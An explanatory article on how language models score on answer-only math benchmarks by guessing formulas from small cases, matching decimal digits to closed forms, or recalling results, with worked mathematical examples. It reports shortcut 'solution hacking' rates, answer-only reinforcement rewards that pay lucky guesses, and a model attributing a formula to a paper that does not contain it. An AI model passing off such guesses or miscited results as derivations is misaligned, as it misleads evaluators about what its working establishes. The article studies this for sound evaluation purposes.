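# How language models reach correct mathematical answers without valid derivations

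## What it means to get the right answer without a valid derivation

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare the mathematical ability of such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring. On many of the hardest benchmarks, a program scores each solution only by comparing its final answer with a stored correct one, so the working does not affect the score. Problems scored this way are answer-checked problems.

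When a problem is graded only on its final answer, a model can solve it with a valid derivation, a chain of justified steps that establishes the answer and rules out the alternatives. It can also continue a pattern from a few small cases, recognise a number from its decimal expansion, or recall the answer to a similar problem. A correct answer gets the same score whichever method the model used, so a high score shows that the model often finds right answers, but not how often its working justifies them.

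### Why benchmarks check only the answer

Some benchmarks mark only the final answer, mainly because of cost. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) consists of 25 problems that mathematicians drew from their own research, many of which had taken them weeks. Each has a unique answer in closed form (an exact expression in standard constants and functions, such as π²/6), so answers are marked right or wrong, with no partial credit. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. Under its instructions, a correct submission earns one point and any other earns none. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation earns no points.

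Anyone comparing short answers has to recognize that "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" are the same answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for this comparison, and the model's verdicts matched those of human graders on 791 of 800 solutions.

Checking an argument is harder than checking an answer. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well automatic graders mark university-level proofs, 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of written proofs for which thirty expert referees reviewed just 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Human markers also don't always agree. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) puts their agreement at about 90.4% in competitions that mark solutions as either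 right or wrong.

For some problems, a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can verify each step of the derivation. *FrontierMath Erdős* relies on one. But someone has to state the problem in the formal language, and the model has to write its proof in it. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) named this translation as the main obstacle to wider use.

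*First Proof* (2026) points out that short answers, such as integers and symbolic expressions, also suit reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training reinforces the ones that earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer with a valid proof.

Luong and colleagues, who build such benchmarks, write that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) goes further and concludes that answer-only tests measure question-answering ability and do not directly test reasoning. They can still provide indirect evidence, since a right answer that is hard to reach by other means suggests reasoning. The strength of that evidence depends on how often right answers come with sound arguments, which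 has to be measured.

### One answer, four kinds of working

Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. One solver starts adding and gets running totals of 1, 4, 9 and 16. These are the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the solver squares 1,000 and writes 1,000,000.

Another solver proves the rule by induction. The first odd number is 1, which is 1². Suppose the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so if the rule holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for every n, including 1,000. This solver also writes 1,000,000, and both solvers get the point.

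The four small sums fit more than one formula. For example, n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, but then it gives 49, where the true fifth sum is 25. The pattern-spotter's working doesn't exclude this formula or the many others like it, but the induction does.

Two more solvers complete the set of cases that people tend to confuse.

| Case | Working on the odd-number problem | Does it establish the answer? |
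|---|---|---|
| Valid derivation, as the author planned | Proves by induction that the sum is n² | Yes |
| Unintended method that still proves the answer | Pairs 1 with 1,999, 3 with 1,997 and so on: 500 pairs, each adding up to 2,000 | Yes |
| Unjustified correct answer | Sees squares in 1, 4, 9, 16 and squares 1,000 | No |
| Correct answer with a harmless slip | Gives the induction, but remarks in passing that the thousandth odd number is 2,001 (it is 1,999) | Yes; the proof never uses the remark |

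An unintended method is a route that the problem's author did not plan. It may not test what the author wanted to test, but it can still be sound mathematics, and *QEDBENCH* instructed its graders to give full credit to any complete proof that departed from the reference solution. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about and that removed much of the intended work. Epoch AI calls this analysis preliminary. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* confirms that models are allowed to look up papers, so the answer has a proof behind it if the preprint's result is correct and the model applied it properly.

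A correct answer is unjustified when its derivation has a gap or an error at a step the argument needs, whereas a slip anywhere else is harmless. One can tell the two apart by removing the faulty line and checking whether the argument still holds. The induction, for example, still holds without the remark about 2,001.

Some errors are hard to sort this way. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe a solver who computes x = −5 where the true value is 5, on a problem that asks only for |x|. They class the error as one that does not affect the answer. The error doesn't change the final number, but the solver's only basis for that number is the false value of x. A lenient marker could reasonably call it a sign error and move on, and a strict one could reasonably object that the solver never established |x| = 5.

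### The same technique can prove or merely guess

A list of forbidden techniques can't separate sound working from unsound, because the same technique can be either, depending on how it is used. One example is testing candidates to find every two-digit number that equals twice the product of its digits. A solver who tests all ninety numbers from 10 to 99 finds only 36 (2 × 3 × 6 = 36), which proves the answer is complete. A solver who tests upward from 10 and stops at 36 gives the same answer, but has only guessed that none of the 63 untested numbers works.

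If the problem is instead worded as "exactly one two-digit number has this property; find it", the solver can legitimately stop at 36, because the wording guarantees that no other number qualifies. The same working, line for line, is then enough to justify the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of "solution hacking" (a correct answer reached by a shortcut that replaces the step being tested) on this point, and applies it to other techniques too. Computing individual cases is sound when they cover every possibility or when a general proof follows. Evaluating an expression numerically is a sensible way to check a result the solver has already derived, but a poor substitute for deriving it. A solver can quote an established theorem, as is ordinary in mathematics, but can't legitimately assert as "known" the very formula that the problem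 asks for.

Ren and colleagues' definition covers both whether the working establishes the answer and whether it exercises the skill that the problem targets, and a solution can do one without the other. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, tested the odd numbers in a narrow range for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. They class this as a hack because the model only checked a candidate against the given product. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match shows that the six primes are correct, provided that the primality tests were sound. By the distinctions in the table, this is an unintended method that proves its answer, although it may well fail to test number theory.

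### Five shortcuts

Here, a shortcut is any procedure that produces a candidate answer without a valid derivation. Most of the discussion concerns five such procedures.

- Small-case extrapolation means computing the first few cases, fitting a rule to them and applying the rule to the case in question, as with the odd numbers.
- Recognising a closed form means computing a quantity to many decimal places and finding an exact expression that matches, so that 1.644934… becomes π²/6.
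- Assuming symmetry or typicality means supposing that the best configuration is the most regular one, or that the object in the problem behaves like most objects of its kind; Mang and colleagues cite a model that took a triangle to be equilateral in order to find its largest area, which happened to be right.
- Relying on an unproved statement means using a conjecture, or an estimate from probability, as if it were a theorem.
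- Recall means producing the answer to the same or a similar problem from memory, with or without an argument attached afterwards.

Each of these is also a normal way for a mathematician to find out what to prove. If a mathematician guesses a closed form from decimals and then proves it, the derivation is valid even though it began with a guess. The procedure is a shortcut when no proof follows. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) report such a case in *Beyond benchmark scores*, where OpenAI's o3-mini-high made a correct conjecture and, without trying to prove it, used it to get the right answer.

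### Why reported frequencies differ

Estimates of how often models reach correct answers without valid derivations depend on what researchers count. Researchers usually call these cases "false positives", but two studies define the term differently. Wang and colleagues allowed annotators to ignore minor errors that don't affect the final answer, while Mang and colleagues put such errors in a separate category and included them in the total.

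The number of flawed derivations depends substantially on how strict the marker is. Mang and colleagues sorted 131 instances of flawed working behind correct answers from one small model. Fifteen were errors that didn't affect the answer. In another 34, the largest group, the model performed an operation without checking a required condition that turned out to hold, such as dividing by x without confirming that x is not zero. Leaving out the harmless errors leaves 116. A marker who also forgave the unchecked conditions would count 82, but that would be generous, since dividing by x can lose a solution at x = 0 and the model had not ruled one out.

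Looking for errors line by line and looking for shortcuts also pick out different solutions. Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker, which looks for mistakes in individual lines, on 226 correct solutions that they had already sorted. It found fault with 62 of the 117 that used no shortcut, because of local slips, and passed 16 of the 109 that did. A numerical search can be free of errors from beginning to end. On that sample the checker would report 69% of correct answers as flawed, against the 48% that relied on a shortcut. (Neither percentage says anything about models in general, since the researchers chose the mix.)

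Ho and colleagues use an even looser term, "cheesing". They explain it as essentially guessing an answer without going through all the intended reasoning, but they label their chart of it "not solving the problem as intended". Unlike the explanation, that label also covers a proof that the problem's author had not foreseen.

The shortcut rate also depends on whether it is measured over all attempts or only over correct answers. Ren and colleagues report both, and the two differ substantially for GPT-4.1, which they included as a deliberately weak model. On hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, a panel of judges (language models that assess another model's written solution) found a shortcut in 60.4% of its attempts and in 44.1% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 604 would contain a shortcut. Only about 101 would end in a correct answer, and about 44 of those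 would rest on a shortcut. The other 560 attempts with shortcuts would end in wrong answers, so those shortcuts would not raise the score.

A benchmark score should be discounted using the share of correct answers that came from shortcuts. The share of all attempts that used shortcuts is better evidence of what a model does when it is stuck. The two are especially easy to confuse in this study because its formal definition of a hack requires a correct answer, but its rate over all attempts includes failed shortcuts.

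The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning depends on how researchers select the answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), an early study, found incomplete or incorrect reasoning behind about 8% of one model's correct answers when the model answered each competition problem once. The model then tried each problem 256 times, and the researchers looked at problems where the most common answer was wrong but at least one attempt was right. Among those correct attempts, they put the rate at 30%. With enough attempts, a model will reach a right answer by luck, and a score that credits a problem when any attempt succeeds will count it.

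## Extrapolating from small cases: when the pattern holds and when it breaks

Small-case extrapolation means fitting a rule to the first few cases and applying it to the one in question. It is most tempting when a problem asks for a value too large to compute directly, such as the number of ways to arrange 1,000 objects under some restriction. A language model that can run code can compute the small cases quickly, but some rule will always fit the results. For any five values, there is a polynomial of degree four or less (no power of n above n⁴) that fits them all, and for any six, there is one of degree five or less. A match is stronger evidence when the rule is short and fits many values, but the rule can still fail at the next case.

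### Five counts and two predictions

Suppose every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line (a chord), and no three chords cross at the same place. With 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, the chords cut the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The obvious rule is doubling, which predicts 32 regions for six points.

Another solver looks at the gaps between the counts, which are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Taking gaps again and again gives 1, 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, then a single 1. If that last 1 stays constant, which amounts to fitting a polynomial of degree four, working back up gives 31 for six points, which is correct. Both rules fit all five counts exactly, and a solver who had only the counts would probably choose doubling, since it is simpler. *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals* (Majumdar and Trizac, 2019) uses the example as a warning about extrapolating patterns.

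We can find the number of regions by drawing the chords one at a time. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord it crosses. The disc starts as one region, so the total is 1 plus the number of chords plus the number of crossings. Each pair of points gives one chord. Each set of four points gives one crossing, because only one of the three ways to pair them up gives chords that cross. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the count is 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4). This is a polynomial of degree four, since C(n, 4) equals n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

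Once a solver has shown that the count is a polynomial of degree at most four, the same five drawings that supported the wrong guess are enough to determine it. Two different polynomials of degree at most four cannot agree at five values, because their difference would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most four, which can be zero at no more than four values. So only one such polynomial fits the drawings, and its value at six is 31.

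The count for n points is the sum of the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle that has n entries. Up to five points, that sum covers the whole row, and a complete row always adds up to a power of two, so the count doubles with each new point. The row for six points is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, so the first five entries miss the final 1 and the sum is 31.

(A careful drawing can mislead too. If the six points are equally spaced, three chords meet at the centre and only 30 regions appear.)

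### When a finite check is a proof

Coincidences like this are common. *The strong law of small numbers* (Guy, 1988) collects 35 patterns, mostly from number theory and discrete mathematics, that appear in the first few cases but fail on closer inspection. Guy's "law" is that there are too few small numbers for all the uses people have for them. Many unrelated sequences begin with whole numbers below 20, so some are bound to match for the first few terms.

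Zeilberger (2016), in the position paper *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law*, argued that people should not overstate warnings about extrapolating from small cases. For some kinds of formula, a handful of cases is enough.

Polynomials are the simplest example. If a solver knows that the answer is a polynomial in n of degree at most d, then d + 1 values determine it. The solver who guessed the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers from 1, 4, 9 and 16 could have proved the formula n² this way. Adding up the values of a degree-one polynomial such as 2n − 1 always gives a polynomial of degree two, so the solver only had to state this fact, and the first three cases would have completed the proof.

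The solver has to know that the answer is a polynomial, though, and not just roughly how fast it grows. For example, n²/4 rounded down to a whole number grows like a square, and at n = 0, 2 and 4 it gives 0, 1 and 4, exactly as n²/4 does. But at n = 3 it gives 2, while n²/4 gives 2.25.

A similar result covers linear recurrences, which are rules that compute each term of a sequence as a fixed linear combination of the terms just before it. The order is the number of earlier terms the rule uses. The Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...) have a recurrence of order 2 because each term is the sum of the previous two. If a solver knows that a sequence obeys a recurrence of order at most d, the first 2d terms determine all the others. This is because the difference between any two such sequences obeys a recurrence of order at most 2d. If the sequences agree on their first 2d terms, their difference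 begins with 2d zeros, so every later term of the difference is also zero and the sequences are identical.

Four terms are enough to find the rule for the Fibonacci numbers if we already know that each term is a times the previous one plus b times the one before that. The terms 1, 1, 2, 3 give a + b = 2 and 2a + b = 3, so a and b are both 1. Without knowing the form of the rule, even ten terms are not enough. MathWorld lists a sequence formed by rounding e^((n−1)/2) up to a whole number, starting from n = 0. Its first ten terms, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and 55, match the Fibonacci numbers, but its eleventh is 91 and the eleventh Fibonacci number is 89. The exponential grows by a factor of about 1.649 at each step and the Fibonacci numbers by about 1.618, but rounding up removes the difference for the first ten terms.

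The eleventh term is the answer to an actual test question. Boye and Moëll (2025), in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, asked models how many ways there are to tile a 10 × 2 grid with dominoes. The counts for grids of length 0 to 9 are the ten numbers above, which alone give a solver no grounds for preferring 89 to 91. But every tiling ends either with one upright domino, leaving a grid of length 9, or with two flat ones, leaving a grid of length 8, so the count is 55 + 34 = 89.

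When a model computes a few cases and fits a formula to them, the formula is a guess, however many cases match, unless the solution also argues that the true answer has the form the model assumed. A marker should look for that argument, because a solution that includes it may be complete.

### Patterns that fail late

Checking more cases is of limited help, because some patterns hold for many cases before they fail. A well-known example uses the function sinc x, which is sin x divided by x (and 1 at x = 0). The integral of sinc x from 0 to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the integrand by sinc(x/3), then also by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13), leaves the integral at π/2. Including the next factor, sinc(x/15), makes it slightly less than π/2.

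Borwein and Borwein (2001) studied these integrals, now called Borwein integrals, in *Some Remarkable Properties of Sinc and Related Integrals*. *Borwein integral(s)* gives the drop as about 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ when the integral runs over the whole line, which makes it 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ here. To ten decimal places, the new value and π/2 are both 1.5707963268. According to Majumdar and Trizac, the discrepancy first appeared in a numerical calculation and was attributed to a software bug.

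Majumdar and Trizac explain the failure with a crowd of random walkers who all start at 0. On the first step, each moves to a random position between −1 and 1, which spreads the crowd evenly over that interval. The second step moves each walker by at most 1/3 in either direction, the third by at most 1/5, and so on. The integral is π times the density of walkers at 0. That density is 1/2 after the first step and stays there as long as equal numbers of walkers arrive at 0 and leave it, which can only change once walkers from the edges of the crowd can reach 0. Up to the factor with 1/13, the later steps can carry them at most 1/3 + 1/5 + ... + 1/13 ≈ 0.955, less than the distance of 1 they need to cover. Adding 1/15 brings the total to about 1.022.

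The cause also makes the failure predictable. *An approach to Borwein integrals* (2024) gives the general condition. With frequencies of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, as here, or any others, the simple value holds while the largest frequency exceeds the sum of the rest, and fails once that sum is larger. Majumdar and Trizac describe a version with an extra factor of cos x, which fails only when the later terms add up to more than 2 instead of 1. Its pattern holds for 56 sinc factors and fails at the 57th. *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) describes a related identity, between a sum and an integral, which holds until the frequencies add up to more than 2π. If the frequencies are the reciprocals of the primes that end in 9, that takes roughly 10^102,832,732,165 factors. Anyone who knows the condition can predict this failure, though nobody could ever find it by checking cases.

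Whether the wrong rule still gives a correct answer depends on the precision required. *The Borwein integrals* (Cook, 2024) points out that as the factors 1/15, 1/17 and so on accumulate, the integral never falls more than about 0.0000352 below π/2. The extrapolated answer of π/2 is therefore correct to four decimal places for any number of factors, but it is wrong as an exact value from 1/15 onwards.

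Pólya's conjecture held for far longer than the Borwein pattern. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1, and 1, which has no prime factors, scores +1. The running totals for 1 to 10 are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0. Pólya conjectured in 1919 that the total is never positive from 2 onwards. The numerical support at the time was a calculation up to 1,500 (Humphries, 2011, *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture*). Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958. Tanaka found the first failure at 906,150,257, where the total reaches +1 (Tanaka, 1980, *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*).

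The total stays negative for so long because, on the usual assumptions, it combines a steady drift of about −0.68 times the square root of x, where x is the number reached so far, with a sum of many waves whose frequencies come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The total becomes positive only when enough waves peak together to outweigh the drift, which is rare. *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* mentions a search up to 250 billion that found no failures beyond those Tanaka had already located.

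Mathematicians doubted the conjecture before anyone had a counterexample, even though every computed value agreed with it. Ingham had shown that it would imply an exact whole-number relation among the zeros' frequencies. Nobody had any reason to expect such a relation, and the conjecture did turn out to be false.

Humphries describes two related sums that show this even more clearly. In both, each score is divided by a power of n before being added to the total. With the fourth root of n, the total is negative from 11 up to 10¹², the limit of the calculation. With the square root, it is never positive from 17 up to the same limit. Although the numerical records are almost identical, mathematicians expect the fourth-root total to change sign infinitely often and conjecture that the square-root total never becomes positive again. Neither claim has been proved. The different expectations come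 from the theory of the zeta function, because the trillion computed values don't distinguish the two cases.

The square-root total also illustrates the opposite mistake. It is slightly positive at 16, so someone who checked only the first 16 cases would reject a statement that is probably true from 17 onwards. Guy also warned of this mistake in the line "Early exceptions eclipse eventual essentials," which is quoted in the *law of small numbers* entry in an online glossary of primes.

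Some patterns fail early enough for a short program to find the exception. Up to any given number, there are usually more primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave a remainder of 1. *On variants of Pólya's conjecture* (2026) cites Leech's discovery that the primes with remainder 1 lead by one at 26,861. A model reasoning from the first dozen primes would miss this exception.

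### How Deep Think solved the stack-sorting problem

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes how Deep Think, a 2025 Google model, got the right answer to a problem by extrapolation. Google commissioned the evaluation, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. The problem is a variant of one of the few public samples from FrontierMath, and it exists only because a mathematical error in the original submission changed the problem's meaning.

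The problem describes the stack-sorting map without naming it, so a solver has to recognise it. This map partly sorts a list of different numbers using a stack, from which only the top item can be removed. It reads the list from left to right. Before adding a number to the stack, it moves every smaller number from the stack to the output, and at the end it empties the stack into the output. The list 3, 1, 2 comes out fully sorted. The list 2, 3, 1 comes out as 2, 1, 3, which has one descent, meaning a place where a number is followed by a smaller one. The problem concerns the number of descents left in the output.

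Defant (2020), in *Troupes, Cumulants, and Stack-Sorting*, proved an exact formula for the average number of descents after stack-sorting. For a list of n − 1 numbers in random order, that average plus 1 is n × (3 − (1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + ... + 1/n!)). As n grows, the factor multiplying n approaches 3 − e, or about 0.28.

This formula is easy to guess. The table works through every ordering of lists of up to five numbers, 153 orderings in all.

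| Numbers in the list (n − 1) | Average descents + 1 | The same, divided by n | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 7/6 | 7/24 | 1/24 |
| 4 | 17/12 | 17/60 | 1/120 |
| 5 | 203/120 | 203/720 | 1/720 |

The drops are 1/3!, 1/4!, 1/5! and 1/6!. Anyone who divides by n and subtracts will probably see the rule, which is correct. Proving it is harder. Defant used free probability, a theory of random quantities for which the order of multiplication matters, and wrote that it was not at all clear how standard methods could show even that the average divided by n approaches a limit.

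Deep Think reached the answer in two ways. Sometimes it recalled Defant's formula. In Epoch AI's example, it gave the correct formula but credited it to a 2000 paper by Bousquet-Mélou that doesn't contain it. When asked, it named the correct paper but gave the wrong journal and broken links. At other times it tried to derive the formula from scratch. Epoch AI reports that these attempts succeeded only when the model computed the quantity for small n and guessed the formula from those values.

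A solution that quotes Defant's theorem and applies it properly is sound, although the model's citation doesn't lead to the proof. The solution extrapolated from small cases reaches the correct answer without justifying it.

Epoch AI was impressed by the computation, but noted that the guess avoided any deeper understanding of the subject. One problem can't show how often this happens. This one is also more straightforward than the problems Epoch AI aims for even in FrontierMath's lower tiers, which it designs to resist such guessing. GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy also solved the problem, but no model solved it every time.

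### What models did in early 2025

Boye and Moëll's study, now mainly of historical interest, shows how weaker models handled early numerical evidence. They wrote or collected 50 problems that need only high-school mathematics and gave each one once to eight models, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Boye marked all 400 responses by hand, checking both the solution and the answer. In 21 responses (5%), the answer was right but the solution was wrong, which is about 10% of the 211 right answers.

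Such cases were most common on a problem that asks whether the numbers 1 to 12 can be placed on the edges of a cube so that every face has the same total. Seven models worked out that the total would have to be 26. Several then concluded that an arrangement must exist because 26 is a whole number. That doesn't follow, but an arrangement does exist, so their answer was right.

On problem 17, extrapolation led all eight models to the wrong answer. The primes are written in rows of six, left to right on odd rows and right to left on even ones, and the task is to find when the third column first has the largest total. In the first six rows, the lead alternates between the sixth column and the first. The models cited the first few rows and answered that the third column would never lead. According to Boye and Moëll, the third column takes the lead at row 83. They suggest that writing a short program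 may be the only practical way to find this row, and no model tried it.

The next problem in the set is almost the same, with powers of 2 in five columns and a question about the second column. Here "never" is correct, and the proof is short. Each power of 2 is greater than all the smaller ones combined, so the column with the largest power always leads, and that column is always the first or the fifth. A model that answered "never" to both problems after looking at a few rows would get one right and one wrong using the same poor reasoning.

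Problem 19 is to find the smallest number of dots that can be visible on 37 dice standing on a table, given that the number is 15 for one die, 20 for two and 26 for three. The answer is 95, which comes from packing 36 dice into a square and adding one at the side. DeepSeek-R1 found this. Four of the models tried to fit a formula, such as a quadratic, to the three given values, and all four failed. The quadratic through 15, 20 and 26 gives 825 for 37 dice, which have only 777 dots in total.

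## Recognising an exact formula from its decimal digits

A solver who can't derive a quantity can often still compute its decimal digits. If the problem asks for an exact expression, the solver then only has to find one that matches those digits. For example, the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... and π²/6 both come to 1.6449340668 to ten decimal places. Euler worked out the decimals of the sum first and later proved that it equals π²/6.

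Adding the first million terms of this sum gives only about six correct decimal places, because the remaining terms add up to about a millionth. Mathematical software uses faster methods that can produce fifty digits almost at once, and it can also search for an exact formula that matches them.

### How the search works

An integer relation between numbers x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ is a set of whole numbers a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ, not all zero, for which a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + ... + aₙxₙ = 0. To identify an unknown constant, the solver looks for a relation between it and constants that might appear in the answer, such as π, π² and log 2. For example, if s is the sum of inverse squares, the relation is 6s − π² = 0, so s = π²/6. To find out whether a number x is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, the solver looks for a relation between its powers 1, x, x² and so on.

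Euclid's algorithm is enough for two numbers. It subtracts multiples of the smaller number from the larger, then repeats the process with the smaller number and the remainder. Subtracting 1.6449340668 six times from π², which is 9.8696044011, leaves 0.0000000003. Rounding could account for that remainder, so the search ends after one step with the coefficients 6 and −1.

If the solver tries π instead of π², the remainders shrink slowly as the coefficients grow. The first three are 2s − π ≈ 0.148, 11π − 21s ≈ 0.0139 and 122π − 233s ≈ 0.0047. With a true relation, the remainder drops suddenly while the coefficients are still small.

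Longer lists need a more general method, such as LLL (named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász), which looks for short vectors in a grid. To apply it to s, π and π², the solver multiplies each by 10¹⁰, rounds, and writes three rows: (1, 0, 0, 16449340668), (0, 1, 0, 31415926536) and (0, 0, 1, 98696044011). In any whole-number combination of these rows, the first three entries are the coefficients and the fourth is the scaled total. LLL swaps rows and subtracts multiples of one from another to make them shorter. Six times the first row minus the third is (6, 0, −1, −3), which gives the relation 6s = π². For three unrelated numbers of this size, the shortest row would typically have entries of around a thousand.

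The other common method is PSLQ. Ferguson, Bailey and Arno (1996), in *Analysis of PSLQ, an Integer Relation Finding Algorithm*, describe it as a repeated cycle. The input is the list of numbers to high precision. The algorithm replaces the list with whole-number combinations of its entries, records the coefficients, and uses a triangular matrix to decide which entries to combine next. Each cycle has four steps:

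1. Swap two neighbouring entries, and the matching rows of the matrix.
2. Rotate the matrix to make it triangular again.
3. Subtract whole-number multiples of rows from one another to make the matrix entries small, and update the list to match.
4. Stop if an entry of the list has become zero, to within the working precision. The coefficients recorded for that entry are the relation.

If no entry reaches zero, PSLQ eventually runs out of precision, but the matrix still gives a lower bound on the size of any relation. This bound grows as the algorithm proceeds, and with exact arithmetic it proves that no smaller relation exists. PSLQ doesn't have to try every combination. Ferguson and colleagues proved that it finds a relation, if one exists, in a number of cycles that grows at most roughly as n³ + n² log M, where M is the size of the smallest relation.

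Bailey and Borwein (2020) write in *PSLQ* that, in a successful run, the smallest entry in the list shrinks gradually and then suddenly falls to about the limit of the working precision. They add that a fall of 20 or more orders of magnitude almost always indicates a real relation.

### How many digits rule out a chance match

Suppose the list contains five numbers, all about 1 in size, and the solver allows integer coefficients from −100 to 100. Each coefficient has 201 possible values, so there are 201⁵, or about 3.3 × 10¹¹, combinations. Near zero, each interval of length 1 contains about a billion of the resulting weighted sums.

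If the solver knows the five numbers to ten decimal places, each has a rounding error of up to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With coefficients of up to 100, the error in the total can reach 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A solver who accepts every total that close to zero should expect about 50 matches by chance, or 25 if a relation and its negative count as one. Ten decimal places are therefore not enough, but with 20, the expected number of chance matches falls from 50 to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

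In general, n numbers with integer coefficients from −M to M give about (2M + 1)ⁿ combinations, so a match means little unless the number of digits is well above n × log₁₀(M). That threshold is 10 in the example. Bailey and Borwein give essentially the same figure, n times the number of digits in the largest coefficient, as the minimum precision for finding a relation at all. One of their examples is a constant from chaos theory that Broadhurst identified as a root of a polynomial of degree 120. The relation involved 121 powers of the constant and its largest coefficient had 73 digits, so the rule requires at least 8,833 digits, and Broadhurst needed 10,000-digit arithmetic.

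A marker can roughly test a formula given without a proof by comparing the number of digits in its coefficients with the number of digits it reproduces. If the two are about equal, the match is no evidence, since a solver could fit almost any number that way. For example, twenty matching digits are strong evidence for π²/6 but very weak evidence for a sum of ten constants with two-digit coefficients, which also contain twenty digits in total.

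The solver also has to allow for the number of lists tried. *λ∞* (2026), a paper about a newly defined constant, reports 250 PSLQ tests against combinations of 20 familiar constants, using 160 digits and coefficients up to 5,000. The longest lists had ten entries, which gives a threshold of about 37 digits, so 160 digits were ample even for 250 attempts. A further LLL check on 22 numbers gave two outputs with coefficients in the hundreds of billions and no entry in common. The paper treats both as numerical noise.

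A solver who finds a match can double the precision and test the formula again. A false match is much less likely to pass this second test, because the solver is now checking one fixed formula instead of picking the best of 300 billion. If the first match was an accident, each new digit has about a one in ten chance of agreeing, so 20 more digits would all agree about once in 10²⁰ cases. For this reason, *Functional Dilogarithm Identities in Quadratic Fields* (2026) checks two of the relations it reports from PSLQ to between 400 and 500 digits.

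Bailey and Borwein give an even stronger case, a five-fold integral from physics. They computed it to 250 digits, and PSLQ found an expression that matches it about 180 orders of magnitude beyond what chance would explain. They are confident in the result but put a question mark over the equals sign because they had no proof. Their caution is reasonable because the one-in-ten estimate assumes that the digits of a false formula agree only by luck, but there can be a mathematical reason for the agreement.

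### The formula for π that PSLQ found

The best-known success of PSLQ is the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula, which dates from the mid-1990s:

π = the sum over k = 0, 1, 2, ... of (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)]

Ferguson and colleagues give the list that led to the formula, which contains eight sums followed by π. The sum Xⱼ, for j from 1 to 8, adds up 1/(16ᵏ(8k + j)) over all k. PSLQ returned the coefficients 4, 0, 0, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0 and −1, so 4X₁ − 2X₄ − X₅ − X₆ − π = 0.

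The powers of 16 in this formula make it possible to compute base-16 digits of π from any position without computing the earlier ones. According to Bailey and Borwein, mathematicians had long assumed that no such shortcut existed.

Ferguson and colleagues say that finding a relation numerically does not prove it, but a proof of this one soon followed, using only ordinary calculus. Each Xⱼ equals the integral from 0 to 1 of 16yʲ⁻¹/(16 − y⁸). Combining four of these integrals with the coefficients above and cancelling common factors gives the integral of 16(1 − y)/((2 − y²)(y² − 2y + 2)), which is exactly π.

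The hard part was finding the coefficients, and PSLQ did that without giving any reason why they work.

### Sums that match to hundreds of digits and are still wrong

Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, list twelve sums with their supposed values and invite the reader to work out which are exact. Five are exact, and the other seven are approximations that are each correct to at least 30 digits.

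One false formula involves tanh π, which is about 0.99627. For each positive whole number n, n tanh π is rounded down to a whole number and divided by 10ⁿ. The sum of the results matches 1/81 to 267 significant digits but does not equal it.

*Close but no cigar* (2021) explains this with elementary arithmetic. Since tanh π is just below 1, n × tanh π is just below n, and rounding down gives n − 1. If that happened for every n, the total would be 0/10 + 1/100 + 2/1,000 + ..., which is exactly 1/81. But tanh π is about 0.00373 less than 1, so n × tanh π is about 0.00373n less than n. This gap first exceeds 1 at n = 269, where rounding down gives 267 instead of 268, so the total first differs from 1/81 in the 269th decimal place.

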